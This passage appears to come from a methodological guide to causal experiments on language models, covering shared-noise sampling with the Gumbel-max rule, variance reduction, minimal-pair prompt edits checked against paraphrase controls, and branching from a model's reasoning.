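The share of pairs that flip must be between 0.1 and 0.9, whatever the sampler. If *b* is the share of pairs with yes in both runs, the share that flips is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2*b*. *b* can't exceed 0.5, because only half the plain answers are yes. It can't be below 0.1, because the two shares of yes add up to 1.1 and so must overlap by at least 0.1.

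The counterfactual question has an equally wide range of answers. The model answers yes in 60% of hinted runs. In the three rows of the table, the share of those that would have been no without the hint is 0.1/0.6, 0.3/0.6 and 0.5/0.6, or 17%, 50% and 83%. Running the two prompts separately can't settle which share is right, however many runs there are, because all three rows have the same rates of yes, 60% with the hint and 50% without. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives a similar example with two possible answers. If the probability of yes were 0.4 with the hint and 0.5 without, the chance that a hinted yes would have been a no without the hint could be anything from 0 to 100%.

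This matters for any study that reports how often a hint "flips" an answer. With separate random numbers, half the answers in the example flip when the hint is added, but half would also flip if the plain prompt were run twice (an A/A test). The flip rate is hard to interpret on its own, whereas the difference of 0.1 does not depend on the sampler.

### The Gumbel-max rule

A single shared *u* works badly when a model chooses among many thousands of tokens, as real models do. The tokens lie end to end between 0 and 1, so when one near the start becomes more probable, all the later ones shift. Mahale calculated how often two draws would agree for pairs of distributions that differ by 0.18, meaning that 18% of the probability must move to turn one into the other. The best possible coupling gives the same token 82% of the time. A shared *u* did so between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending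 on the number of tokens and how evenly the probability was spread. The distributions were artificial, so these figures don't predict how often draws from a real model would agree.

The usual alternative is the Gumbel-max rule. The sampler draws a separate noise value *g* for every token in the vocabulary and chooses the token with the largest sum of log-probability and noise:

chosen token = the *i* that maximises log pᵢ + gᵢ

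Each gᵢ comes from the Gumbel distribution. A program can generate it by drawing a number *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln *u*). With this noise, the rule chooses each token with exactly its assigned probability, so the output distribution is the same as with any other correct sampling method.

Suppose the noise is 0.3 for yes and 0.6 for no. With the hint, yes scores ln 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.21 and no scores ln 0.4 + 0.6 = −0.32, so the model answers yes. Without the hint, both log-probabilities are −0.69, so yes scores −0.39, no scores −0.09, and the model answers no. The hint changes the answer from no to yes whenever the noise for no is higher than the noise for yes by less than 0.405, which happens 10% of the time.

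The rule has a property called counterfactual stability. When the probabilities change but the noise stays the same, another token can replace the original only if its probability was multiplied by a larger factor than the original token's. Adding the hint multiplies the probability of yes by 1.2 and that of no by 0.8, so a yes given without the hint can't become a no. Removing the hint multiplies the probability of yes by 0.83 and that of no by 1.25, so a yes given with the hint can become a no. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that when only two answers are possible, any sampler with this property flips exactly as many answers as the difference in probabilities requires. In the example that is 10%, as the top row of the table shows.

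Many researchers already use the Gumbel-max rule without knowing it. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, implements it. Running two prompts with the same seed then couples their answers, as long as the software uses the random numbers in the same order. Chatzi and colleagues note that top-p and similar settings can break counterfactual stability, but in their tests shared noise still made the texts more similar under those settings.

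A hint can influence the answer in a coupled pair without changing it. In the example, 90% of answers stay the same, although the hint raises the probability of yes every time. Mahale describes a case in which even redoing the decisive step with the original noise has exactly zero effect. On one run in ten, the step pushes the result up directly and down by the same amount through a later step.

### Whether the noise belongs to the model

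Choosing Gumbel-max gives the counterfactual question a definite answer, but Beckers argues that there is usually no good reason to choose it. On this view, a model that samples is supposed to behave randomly, and how a particular program imitates randomness is a technical detail. The experimenter should therefore answer the question by running the other prompt with new noise. The chance that our yes would have been a no is then 50%, whatever the model answered the first time.

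In one of Beckers's examples, the sampler takes its seed from the time of day. Someone runs a prompt on Tuesday and asks what the most likely output would have been with a different prompt. If the noise counts as part of the model, the answer can depend on whether they ask about that different prompt on Tuesday or on Wednesday, which seems absurd.

Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, each equally likely, and picks 1. The experimenter then changes the prompt in a way that leaves all the probabilities the same. Counterfactual stability implies that the model would certainly have picked 1 with the new prompt too. According to Beckers, the chance is one in 1,000, because the first draw carries no information about what a different prompt would have produced.

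With three or more options, Gumbel-max also does more than stability requires. Beckers gives an example where the options have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model chooses the second. Under the other prompt, the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6, so the original choice is impossible. A fresh run would choose the third option 60% of the time, which stability allows. Gumbel-max raises this to 65%, and Beckers sees nothing in the original choice that justifies the extra five points. Other samplers that satisfy stability can give different probabilities.

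Chatzi and colleagues accept that stability doesn't suit every purpose, and their method doesn't depend on its being the only correct choice. An experimenter who controls the program and has recorded the noise can rerun it with the same noise and a different prompt, and the result is a fact about the model together with its sampler. The same weights with another sampler could give a different answer, so a claim such as "the hint caused this yes" should name the sampling rule. If the experimenter doesn't know the rule, as with most companies' models, only the claim about probabilities is safe.

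Researchers sometimes explain an answer by looking for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different one. Shared noise tends to keep answers close to the original, and Beckers points out that this stability makes such changes harder to find.

### Restarting partway through an answer

With a one-word answer, the experimenter only has to reuse one set of noise values, but in a longer text every token has its own set. Chatzi and colleagues provide an algorithm that changes a token in the middle of an answer and regenerates everything after it with the original noise.

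During the original run, the program saves the state of its random-number generator at every token. To change the 20th token, it copies the first 19 and adds the new one. For the 21st, it restores the state saved at that position, regenerates the noise, calculates new probabilities from the edited text, and applies the Gumbel-max rule. It repeats this for each later token until the answer ends. Saving the states takes much less space than saving the noise, which would take one number for every token in the vocabulary at every position. In PyTorch, a state takes 16 whole numbers.

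Restarting the generator with the original seed would give each new token the wrong noise. The generator would go back to the beginning of its series, but the first 20 tokens are now part of the input, so the model doesn't draw them again. The 21st token would get the noise originally used to draw the first, the 22nd would get the noise used for the second, and so on.

Shared noise can't keep two texts similar if their probabilities become too different. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a short story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a magical island. Then they changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue. With new noise, the wording differed after a few tokens. With the original noise, the next sentence was identical and the one after it began the same way. But Lyra had lost everything in the original story, whereas Maeve used a wish to bring back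 her lost love. Chatzi and colleagues also tested 4,000 edited answers to ordinary user questions, using Llama and another small model, Ministral 8B. With both models, the new text was closer to the old one, on average, when they reused the original noise than when they used new noise.

They also used the method for a within-subject experiment on fictional people. Llama wrote census-style records for 114 of them, listing details such as age, sex, occupation and income. The researchers then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the original noise. For most men, income stayed the same or fell when they became women, and for most women it stayed the same or rose when they became men. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were equal, so a comparison between groups would have missed this, as with List's card dealers. A different sampling rule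 could change which individuals lost income, but with enough records it would not change the average effect.

### Inferring the noise afterwards

Chatzi's algorithm needs the states that the program saved during the original run. Ravfogel and colleagues developed a method for texts whose noise nobody recorded. It uses the fact that each token in the text must have scored higher, with noise included, than every alternative at that position, which rules out many possible noise values.

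For each position, the algorithm calculates the model's logits and draws a total score for the token that appeared. It then draws scores for the other tokens, none higher than the first. Subtracting the logits from these scores gives noise values that would have produced the text. The algorithm can then apply this noise to a changed prompt or model.

Usually, many different sets of noise fit the same text, so the method gives a range of possible counterfactuals rather than one. In the example, a "yes" with the hint shows only that the noise for "no" did not exceed the noise for "yes" by more than 0.405. Repeatedly sampling noise that meets this condition would give "yes" without the hint about five-sixths of the time and "no" about one-sixth of the time. If the program had recorded the original noise, every repetition would give the same answer.

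Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to examine changes to a model's weights. One edit was meant to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, without affecting anything else. They took texts that the unedited model had written from the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences, inferred the noise, and regenerated the texts with the edited model. The new texts differed from the originals by 10 to 15% in edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. This side effect would have been hard to see with new noise, because the texts would have differed even without the edit.

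The method can also process text that no model wrote. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) used it to rewrite students' work to earn a different score while staying close to the original. Here the inferred noise is what a model would have needed to produce the student's words. If the model finds those words very unlikely, the noise mostly reflects how poorly the model fits the writer. McNichols and colleagues warn that Gumbel-max is a modelling choice, so the results don't show what the student would have written.

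### How many runs shared noise saves

Sharing noise is useful even to an experimenter who doesn't care about individual answers, because it can make the estimate of the average effect more precise. The technique comes from computer simulation, where it is known as common random numbers. Score a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and write *H* for the score with the hint and *P* for the score without it. The variance of the difference is

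Var(H − P) = Var(H) + Var(P) − 2 Cov(H, P).

The variance of a yes/no score is the probability of yes times the probability of no, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 with the hint and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 without it. If the runs use separate random numbers, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. With the best coupling, both answers are yes in half the pairs, so the covariance is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2. That reduces the variance of the difference to 0.49 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.09.

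The standard error of an average over *n* pairs is the square root of the variance divided by *n*. To bring it down to 0.02, the experimenter needs 0.49/0.0004 = 1,225 pairs with separate noise, but only 0.09/0.0004 = 225 with the best coupling. A bad coupling can require more pairs than separate noise does. With the sampler that puts the more probable word first, the variance is 0.89, which requires 2,225 pairs.

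Coupled runs can also reduce the number of answers that need scoring. If both answers in a pair are identical, the difference between their scores is zero whatever the score is, so nobody needs to score them. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) uses this to reduce the feedback needed to compare models.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested coupling in comparisons between models. They gave two small Llama models, with about one and three billion weights, the same multiple-choice computer science questions and used the same noise for both. Estimating the difference between the models' scores with an average error of about 0.034 took 40% fewer samples than with separate noise. The reduction reached 75% for sufficiently similar models. For very different models, the scores were practically uncorrelated and the reduction disappeared.

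The formula applies to any two sets of scores, so it also works for one model under two prompts. The 75% saving doesn't carry over, because it depends on how similar the two models' token probabilities were, and a change of prompt may alter the probabilities much less than a change of model, or much more. The saving also shrinks as the effect grows. The hint in the experiment by Guo and colleagues would raise the probability of a typical answer from 20% to 73%, so at least 53% of answers would have to flip. Even with perfect coupling, the variance would fall only from 0.36 to 0.25, which saves about 30% of the runs. Their models also reasoned before answering, which gives coupled runs time to diverge. An experimenter can first run a few dozen coupled pairs and calculate the covariance, since sharing noise won't help if it's close to zero.

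Some measures change when the runs share noise, even with unlimited data. Suppose a judge compares each hinted answer with a plain one and prefers yes to no. With the best coupling, the hinted answer wins 10% of the comparisons and never loses. With separate noise, it wins 30% and loses 20%. The difference between wins and losses is 10 percentage points either way, but the win rate depends on the pairing. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that with three or more models, the pairing can change their ranking. In their experiment, the original version of an eight-billion-weight Llama model tied for first place with a compressed version when the noise was separate, and came first alone when it was shared. Ranking several prompts by win rate could have the same problem, so researchers should choose how to pair the runs beforehand and report it.

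### When the texts drift apart

Matching noise by position works poorly once two texts have different wording. Simulations of epidemics have a similar problem. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a vaccine that has no effect. For each vaccinated person, the program draws one extra random number to check whether the vaccine worked. This shifts all the later draws, so the same seed produces a different epidemic with the vaccine than without it. For example, someone's recovery time may now depend on the number that previously decided whether another person became infected.

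Each simulated epidemic is still valid, and averages over many seeds are still correct. But comparing the same person in both runs no longer shows what the vaccine did to them. Buffalo and colleagues fix this by tying each random number to a particular event, such as a meeting between two given people on a given day, rather than to its position in the series.

A text has no such obvious list of events. Chatzi's algorithm ties noise to token positions, so the 12th token always gets the same noise. If the hint leads the model to begin its answer with "Well," every later word shifts and gets noise that originally applied to a different part of the sentence. The shared noise may then do little more than new noise would. The estimate of the average effect remains correct, but the experimenter loses most of the precision gained by sharing noise, and the comparison between the two particular texts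 becomes less and less meaningful.

*Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) partly fixes this by reusing noise from one position to the next. The sampler starts with one Gumbel noise value for each token in the vocabulary. After each step, it draws a new value for the token just chosen and rescales the others. Noise that favours the word "island" at one position will probably still favour it at the next, so a shift of one or two tokens disrupts the match less. Every token keeps its correct probability. The method helps when two answers have similar content in slightly different places, but it can't match up answers with different content.

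The same token at the same position may mean different things in the two conditions. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an adventure game in which a model meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual version, the model meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face it. A counterfactual based on tokens makes "2" more likely than it would be in a fresh run, so it predicts a bold choice because the model made a cautious one with the same number.

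Their solution is to describe each action by its meaning, such as cautious or bold, and to infer what would have stayed the same at that level. Observing the model hide from the bear then raises the probability of the cautious options in the jungle, whatever numbers those options have. Someone has to choose the right categories, and a different set could change the prediction. Their counterfactuals, like token-level ones, still give the ordinary probabilities for the new prompt when averaged over all the noise.

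Multiple-choice questions can cause the same problem. If the two conditions list the options in different orders, shared noise matches the letter B in one condition with the letter B in the other, even though the letter stands for different answers. The average effect is still correct, but the individual flips are hard to interpret. Attaching the noise to the content of each option would make more sense.

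### From one context to many

The experimenter doesn't need to sample when the answer is a single token whose probability they can read. One run of the plain prompt gives a probability of 0.5, and one run of the hinted prompt gives 0.6. The effect is exactly 0.1, apart from rounding errors, and measuring it takes two runs instead of 225 coupled pairs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues mention this option for questions with two possible answers. It isn't available if the company hides the probabilities or the model reasons before answering.

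That 0.1, however precise, is the hint's effect on one question in one wording. On another question, the same hint might raise the probability of yes by 0.4 or lower it by 0.1. A claim about how the hint affects the model in general needs an average over many contexts, which more runs of one question can't provide.

Suppose the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the experimenter tests *K* questions with *n* coupled pairs each, and the sampling variance is 0.09 for every question, the standard error of the average effect is

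√((0.2² + 0.09/n) / K).

With 100 questions and ten pairs for each, the standard error is 0.022. Reading the exact probabilities would lower it only to 0.020, because the remaining error comes from the choice of questions. Using the same 1,000 pairs on 1,000 different questions, with one pair each, gives 0.011. To also find out which questions the hint affects most, the experimenter needs several pairs per question or the exact probabilities, since a single pair shows only whether one answer changed.

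The pairs should share noise only within a question. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested using the same seed for all the questions in a round. With a shared seed, noise that favours the letter B at a certain step favours it in every question the model answers at that step. Each question keeps its own probabilities, but some groups of questions tend to be right or wrong together. Ali found no such groups in 12 tests where every answer had its own seed.

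Using the same noise for different questions would make the standard error look much smaller than it is when averaging over questions. In an extreme case, 100 one-word questions all have the probabilities from the example and use the same noise. The hint then flips either all the answers or none of them, so the 100 pairs contain no more information than one. Each question should therefore have its own seed, shared by its plain and hinted versions.

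## What it takes to change only one condition

If an experimenter restores a model's starting state and changes one word, any difference in the output beyond sampling noise comes from that change. But experimenters usually want to study something broader than the word, such as how the model treats women or responds to prices, and changing the word can also alter other things the model infers from the prompt.

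A minimal pair is two contexts that differ only in the text under study. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a program that looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies and edits the prompt to find the cause. One prompt asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function takes a random whole number from 0 to one less than max and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies. With the inputs named a and b instead, it got the range wrong in one of 30.

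The calculation is the same in both versions, so the names caused the mistakes. Gemma also made mistakes when the names were "upper" and "lower", but not when they were "multiplier" and "offset". It was apparently relying on names that suggest the ends of a range instead of working through the arithmetic.

Most edits to a prompt are hard to interpret because they can change more than the intended condition. Replacing "he" with "she" changes a patient's gender but also the wording. Raising the price of a drink may lead the model to respond as if the shop were more expensive.

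### Every edit also changes the wording

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosing patients to an eight-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. They left out questions where gender was medically relevant. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped all the gendered words, and 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence of each question. The first figure alone would suggest gender bias, but chance could easily produce a gap that small between the two. A version with 70 billion weights changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

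In epidemiology, a compound treatment is an intervention that combines several changes. A prompt can convey that a patient is a woman through a name, a pronoun or the word "female". The effect of the patient's gender has a single value only if all these versions produce the same result, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. This assumption often fails for language models, because their outputs change with differences in wording that don't affect the meaning.

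An exact rerun measures the full effect of changing "he" to "she" in a particular prompt, including any reaction to the new tokens that has nothing to do with gender, so it doesn't isolate the effect of gender. Coupled runs don't isolate it either, because they remove differences in the sampling noise, and the problem is in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues therefore estimate how much of the change could come from wording alone. They use another model, GPT-5.2, to paraphrase each original prompt, then test whether the gender swap changed the answers more than the paraphrase did.

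### A paraphrase of the same size

The paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit does. Yang and colleagues count the tokens that an edit inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the length of the original. One of their examples is a 58-token description of a patient whose arms ache after sneezing. Swapping the patient's gender changes one token, or 1.7% of the text. The matching paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense" in the description of the ache.

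In one study, larger paraphrases changed more answers. When Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of its answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. The effect of a one-word edit would therefore look small compared with the effect of a paraphrase that rewrites half the text.

GPT-5.2 has up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase within half a percentage point of the target. If it fails, the researchers use the closest attempt that isn't too large. In the main medical experiment, 98% of the paraphrases for gender edits hit the target. For edits that changed more than a fifth of the text, only 43 of 196 paraphrases did, and the rest were all too small. A paraphrase that is too small makes the edit's effect look larger by comparison.

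Each question now has an original, an edited and a paraphrased version. Let *d* be the distance between the model's answer probabilities for two versions. For question *i*, the researchers calculate

Δᵢ = *d*(originalᵢ, editedᵢ) − *d*(originalᵢ, paraphrasedᵢ).

If the edit matters no more than rewording, the average of Δ should be zero or below. A one-sided paired t-test tests whether the average is further above zero than chance would explain. Because both distances come from the same question, some of the variation between stable and unstable questions cancels, as with List's card dealers.

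One of their distances is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions *P* and *Q* with their average *M*:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of yes from 95% to 85%. The model's top answer is still yes, so comparing top answers shows no change, but the divergence is 0.021 and the log-odds of yes fall by 1.2. In simulations where Yang and colleagues knew the true effect, measures based on probabilities detected far more than flip rates did. The gap was greatest when the model gave almost everyone the same answer. For example, Llama 3.1 8B recommended tests or a specialist for 99 of 100 patients, so very few of its answers were close to flipping.

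These measures need the probabilities of the answers, which the experimenter may have to estimate from repeated runs.

### Which effects exceed the paraphrase

MedPerturb is a 2025 data set describing 100 patients. Its creators concluded that gender and writing style influenced models' treatment decisions more than human experts' decisions. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Llama models and added paraphrases. The four edits they tested were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language. Two models, four edits, three treatment questions and five measures of change made 120 tests.

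Only five of these tests were significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a detectable effect beyond that of a paraphrase.

An A/A test alone would have made the edits seem to matter more. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated runs of the same prompt did. In 12 of those 14, it changed them no more than the paraphrase did. The drop from 14 to 2 may be partly because the two comparisons used different statistics.

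So few positive results could also mean that the method is too weak to detect effects. To check, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases, and all five measures detected the effect. The researchers also kept the question but made the patient one year older, which should make no difference. Four measures detected no effect, and the fifth barely crossed the usual threshold for significance.

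The method also found gender bias where the researchers expected it. Qwen3-32B classified the subjects of 4,472 short biographies as professors or nurses. Changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. That would reduce a probability of 50% to 38%, but the model's probabilities were usually too close to 0% or 100% for the shift to change its answer. The gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did.

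The figure of 0.5 comes from a regression that takes the direction of each change into account, whereas a distance measures only its size. Suppose swapping the gender lowers the log-odds by 0.5 for every biography, while paraphrasing lowers them by 0.5 for half the biographies and raises them by 0.5 for the rest. Both edits move the answers equally far, but the average change is −0.5 for the gender swap and zero for the paraphrase.

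This is a reason for caution about another of their results, on DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people of different races, genders and ages. In Llama 3.1 70B, describing someone as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average over 70 scenarios. None of the 14 changes in race, gender or age that Yang and colleagues tested moved the answers significantly further than a paraphrase did. But they compared only how far the answers moved, not in which direction, so they could have missed a consistent shift in favour of one group.

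Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly. A "fairly intense" ache may be worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a doctor might reasonably take that into account. If so, some paraphrases change answers for good reasons, and the test compares the gender swap with too large a baseline. With only 100 patients, the test could also miss a real effect. After a null result, gender may therefore still have an effect that the researchers could not distinguish from that of rewording. Even an effect no larger than that of rewording matters to a patient whose diagnosis depends on her gender.

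### Using several wordings

Researchers can also write several versions of the pair, for example by describing a patient in ten wordings and swapping the gender in each. If the effect is similar across wordings, it probably doesn't depend on one particular phrase. But answers to the same wording are not independent of each other, and the analysis has to account for this.

In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had models play shoppers of different ages, jobs and incomes and asked whether each would be interested in a product that another customer had described. All the shoppers read the same paraphrases. As a check, the researchers split 50 paraphrases about buying sneakers into two halves and compared the halves as if they described different products. Two standard tests should have found a difference about 5% of the time, but in some set-ups they found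 one more than 80% of the time.

These tests treat each shopper as independent evidence, but an unusual wording can shift all the shoppers' responses in the same direction. Sharing a random seed across questions causes a similar problem.

Helm and Priebe solve this by averaging over the shoppers first, which gives one difference between the conditions for each wording. If the conditions have the same effect, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The test randomly flips the signs of these differences many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the overall average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

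Five wordings are too few for this test. They allow only 32 combinations of signs, and two of those (the real one and its mirror image) always match the real average in size, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 6.25%. With six wordings it can fall to 3.1%. Adding wordings also helps more than repeating answers to the same wording. For nearly every model Helm and Priebe tested, using 20 wordings with five answers each was more sensitive than using five wordings with 20 answers each.

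### What the model fills in

Even with many wordings, the two conditions may lead the model to assume different things about what the prompt doesn't mention. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this when they used GPT-4o mini to simulate shoppers. They chose 40 products, including a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, and set 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the normal price. They asked the model 50 times at each price whether it would buy the product.

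The researchers also surveyed 1,000 Americans and excluded nine of them. Each person saw all 40 products at random prices. As prices rose, fewer people wanted to buy, but the model's demand first rose and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

To find out what else changed with the price, they gave the model similar prompts with a blank to fill in. At higher prices, the model filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing brand and a longer time until the product expired.

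These assumptions are sensible, because a shop that charges a lot for one drink probably charges a lot for others. But an experimenter who changes one price wants everything else to stay the same. A real participant has already made their last purchase, and a random price in a survey can't alter it. The simulated customer's past is only what the model infers from the prompt, so a new price can change it.

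In Pearl's notation, the experimenter wants to know P(buy | do(price = $12)), the probability that a customer buys the product if someone sets its price to $12. But the prompt can equally be read as a question about P(buy | price = $12), the probability of a purchase when the product happens to cost $12. These probabilities can differ because products that happen to cost more may also be better or come from different shops. When they differ, the same prompt can't produce the right answer to both questions, however good the model is.

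This explains the strange demand curve well, but the evidence is indirect. The model filled in the blanks in separate runs, so we know what it associates with a high price but not whether those associations affected its purchases. The people also answered 40 questions in a row, whereas the model answered each question in a fresh run.

### Why adding details helps only partly

Stating the missing facts in the prompt can help. Giving each simulated customer details such as age, income and household brought the model's demand curve closer to the human one. But any fact in the prompt can also influence the answer more than it would in real life. When the prompt gave a competing brand's price as $8.26, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost that much or less, and never if it cost more. Real shoppers may not know the other price, or may prefer Coca-Cola.

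Gui and Toubia then used profiles of real participants in a repeat of the survey. With 14 demographic details in the prompt, the model's predictions of the share of people who would buy were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how easily each person spends money reduced the error to 9.7 points, but adding further details, such as numeracy and attitudes to the environment, gradually raised it to about 20.

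Researchers don't face this trade-off when they study people, because they can adjust for income after the experiment without mentioning it during the experiment.

### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia recommend describing the experiment in the prompt. In their revised instructions, they tell the model that it is an expert in predicting customer behaviour, that the price is drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know it is random. A random price carries no information about the shop, so the model has no basis for inferring anything from it.

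With these instructions, GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 53.2 to 39.7 percentage points, which is still far too large for a useful forecast. Error also fell for the other OpenAI models tested, by between 1% and over 60%. The researchers then trained GPT-4o mini on survey answers about some products and tested it on others. Using the new instructions in both training and testing lowered its error from 13.4 to 11.3 points.

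The revised instructions also change two things at once. They disclose that the price is random, and they change the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behavior. The new role may be responsible for some of the improvement. A third version that keeps the expert role but doesn't disclose that the price is random would help separate the two effects.

The main objection to this remedy is that it again lets participants guess the hypothesis, as Greenwald's worker did with the lighting. Models can also react to information about the experiment. In the repeat of Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B almost never followed the group until the instructions named the experiment.

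How serious this is depends on the purpose of the study. Gui and Toubia use the model to predict what people would do. The customer in their prompt still doesn't know about the design, and the survey shows whether the extra information makes the predictions more accurate. Without human data for comparison, a researcher couldn't tell whether the model was predicting customers' behavior or repeating the usual results of such experiments.

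If the aim is to study the model itself, telling it about the experiment creates a different condition, and the results may not apply to a model that hasn't been told. The researcher may also want to include the model's assumptions in what is measured. If a shopping assistant treats a high price as a sign of quality, that inference is part of how it responds to prices, and removing it would give a misleading picture.

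A hint attributed to a dog may lead the model to infer that the user is joking or is a child. A researcher studying how the message affects the model's answers should not control for those inferences, because they are part of the effect. They need to be ruled out only for a narrower claim, such as that the model trusts the dog's opinion.

A researcher could also explain the change within the story, for example by saying that the shop picks a new price at random every morning. The price then gives no information about quality, and the prompt doesn't mention an experiment. But a shop that sets its prices at random is unusual, and the model might react to that.

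### When the answer format is part of the edit

Even a yes/no question can combine several factors. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten models 20 moral dilemmas and asked in separate runs whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it. A model with a consistent view should answer yes to one question and no to the other. Huang measures departures from this with the score

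*b* = P(yes to "approve") − P(no to "oppose").

The score is 0 for a consistent model, −1 for one that always answers no and +1 for one that always answers yes. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, so it almost always answered no.

A "no" from the model may reflect a bias toward that word, or toward the second option in "yes or no", rather than a general reluctance to endorse things. Huang therefore repeated the questions with "no or yes", so that a bias toward the second option would favour "yes" while a bias toward the word "no" would still favour "no". Half the difference between the two scores gives the effect of position, and half their sum gives the effect of the word. Sonnet scored −0.91 with "yes" first and about −0.48 with "no" first, which gives −0.21 for position and −0.70 for the word.

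These questions still pair each verdict with a fixed word. To separate the two, Huang replaced yes and no with the letters A and B, and varied which letter meant yes and which came first.

| Model, without reasoning | Score with "yes" first | Effect of position | Effect of the word | Preference for an affirmative verdict, with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
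| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

When Sonnet answered with neutral letters, it showed no clear bias towards either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary yes/no test but strongly favoured affirmative verdicts when it answered with letters. A bias towards affirmative verdicts and a bias against the word "yes" would cancel out in a yes/no question, so a model with both can score near zero.

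The prompts in Huang's pairs differed in a single word, "APPROVE" or "OPPOSE", and Huang checked that everything else was identical to the byte. But Luna's preference depended heavily on that pair of words, and the result didn't carry over to another way of asking about the same choice. When Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action, the preference fell from +0.42 to +0.13. It fell by similar amounts with two other sets of labels, and none of the new figures was clearly different from zero.

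Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. When both classified a reply, they agreed 99.3% of the time. Letting models answer freely removes the printed options, but the experimenter then needs a reliable way to classify the replies.

### Building and checking a minimal pair

1. Decide what the claim is about. To show that one sentence affects a model's answers to a set of questions, it is enough to run them with and without it. For a claim about gender, price or trust, list what else the edit might change, and decide which of the model's inferences belong to the effect.

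2. Make the smallest edit that leaves the text natural and consistent. If a patient becomes a woman, every pronoun has to change, or the model will read a contradictory description. Then compare the two complete contexts token by token, including the system instructions.

3. Add a control edit of the same size. For a replaced word, this can be a paraphrase that changes as many tokens. For an added line, it can be a different line in the same place. In the dog experiment, "My dog is asleep under the desk. What do you think?" would show the effect of mentioning a dog without giving its opinion. "One of the options is (X). What do you think?" would show the effect of repeating the letter.

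4. Write the pair in at least six wordings, and preferably 20, with each wording in both conditions. Average the differences within each wording before testing them. If the effect has an expected direction, test the signed change as well as its size.

5. Look for unintended inferences. In separate runs, ask the model to fill in details that should be the same in both conditions, such as the user's age or the difficulty of the question. If its answers differ, change the scenario or make a narrower claim. Stating the missing detail can also help, but it may give that detail too much weight.

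6. If the model has to choose between printed options, vary their order and labels in both conditions.

7. Test the method on a question where the edit must change the answer and on one where it should not. "Is this patient male?" serves both purposes for Yang and colleagues, first with a gender swap and then with an extra year of age.

Checking thousands of pairs by hand is impractical, so Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to discard edits that changed several things at once. The model also removed cases where the output seemed to change for no clear reason, such as when small edits changed the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna.

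The analysis also needs to be checked. An experimenter can do this by repeatedly splitting the wordings of one condition into two halves and comparing them, as Helm and Priebe did with their sneakers. If a test at the 5% level finds a difference in much more than 5% of the splits, it is probably treating related answers as independent.

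## Restarting a model partway through its reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, an experimenter can edit the reasoning as they would a prompt. They can cut it off after any sentence, insert different text and let the model continue.

A branch is a continuation generated from a saved point in a model's reasoning. The experimenter saves the prompt and the reasoning up to that point, then gives both back to the model, which restores its state apart from rounding differences. They generate perhaps 100 continuations with new sampling noise and record how each one ends. Then they change or remove the next sentence, generate another 100 and compare the outcomes. These experiments usually need open-weight models, because companies hide the raw reasoning of many of their closed models.

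### How much one sentence matters

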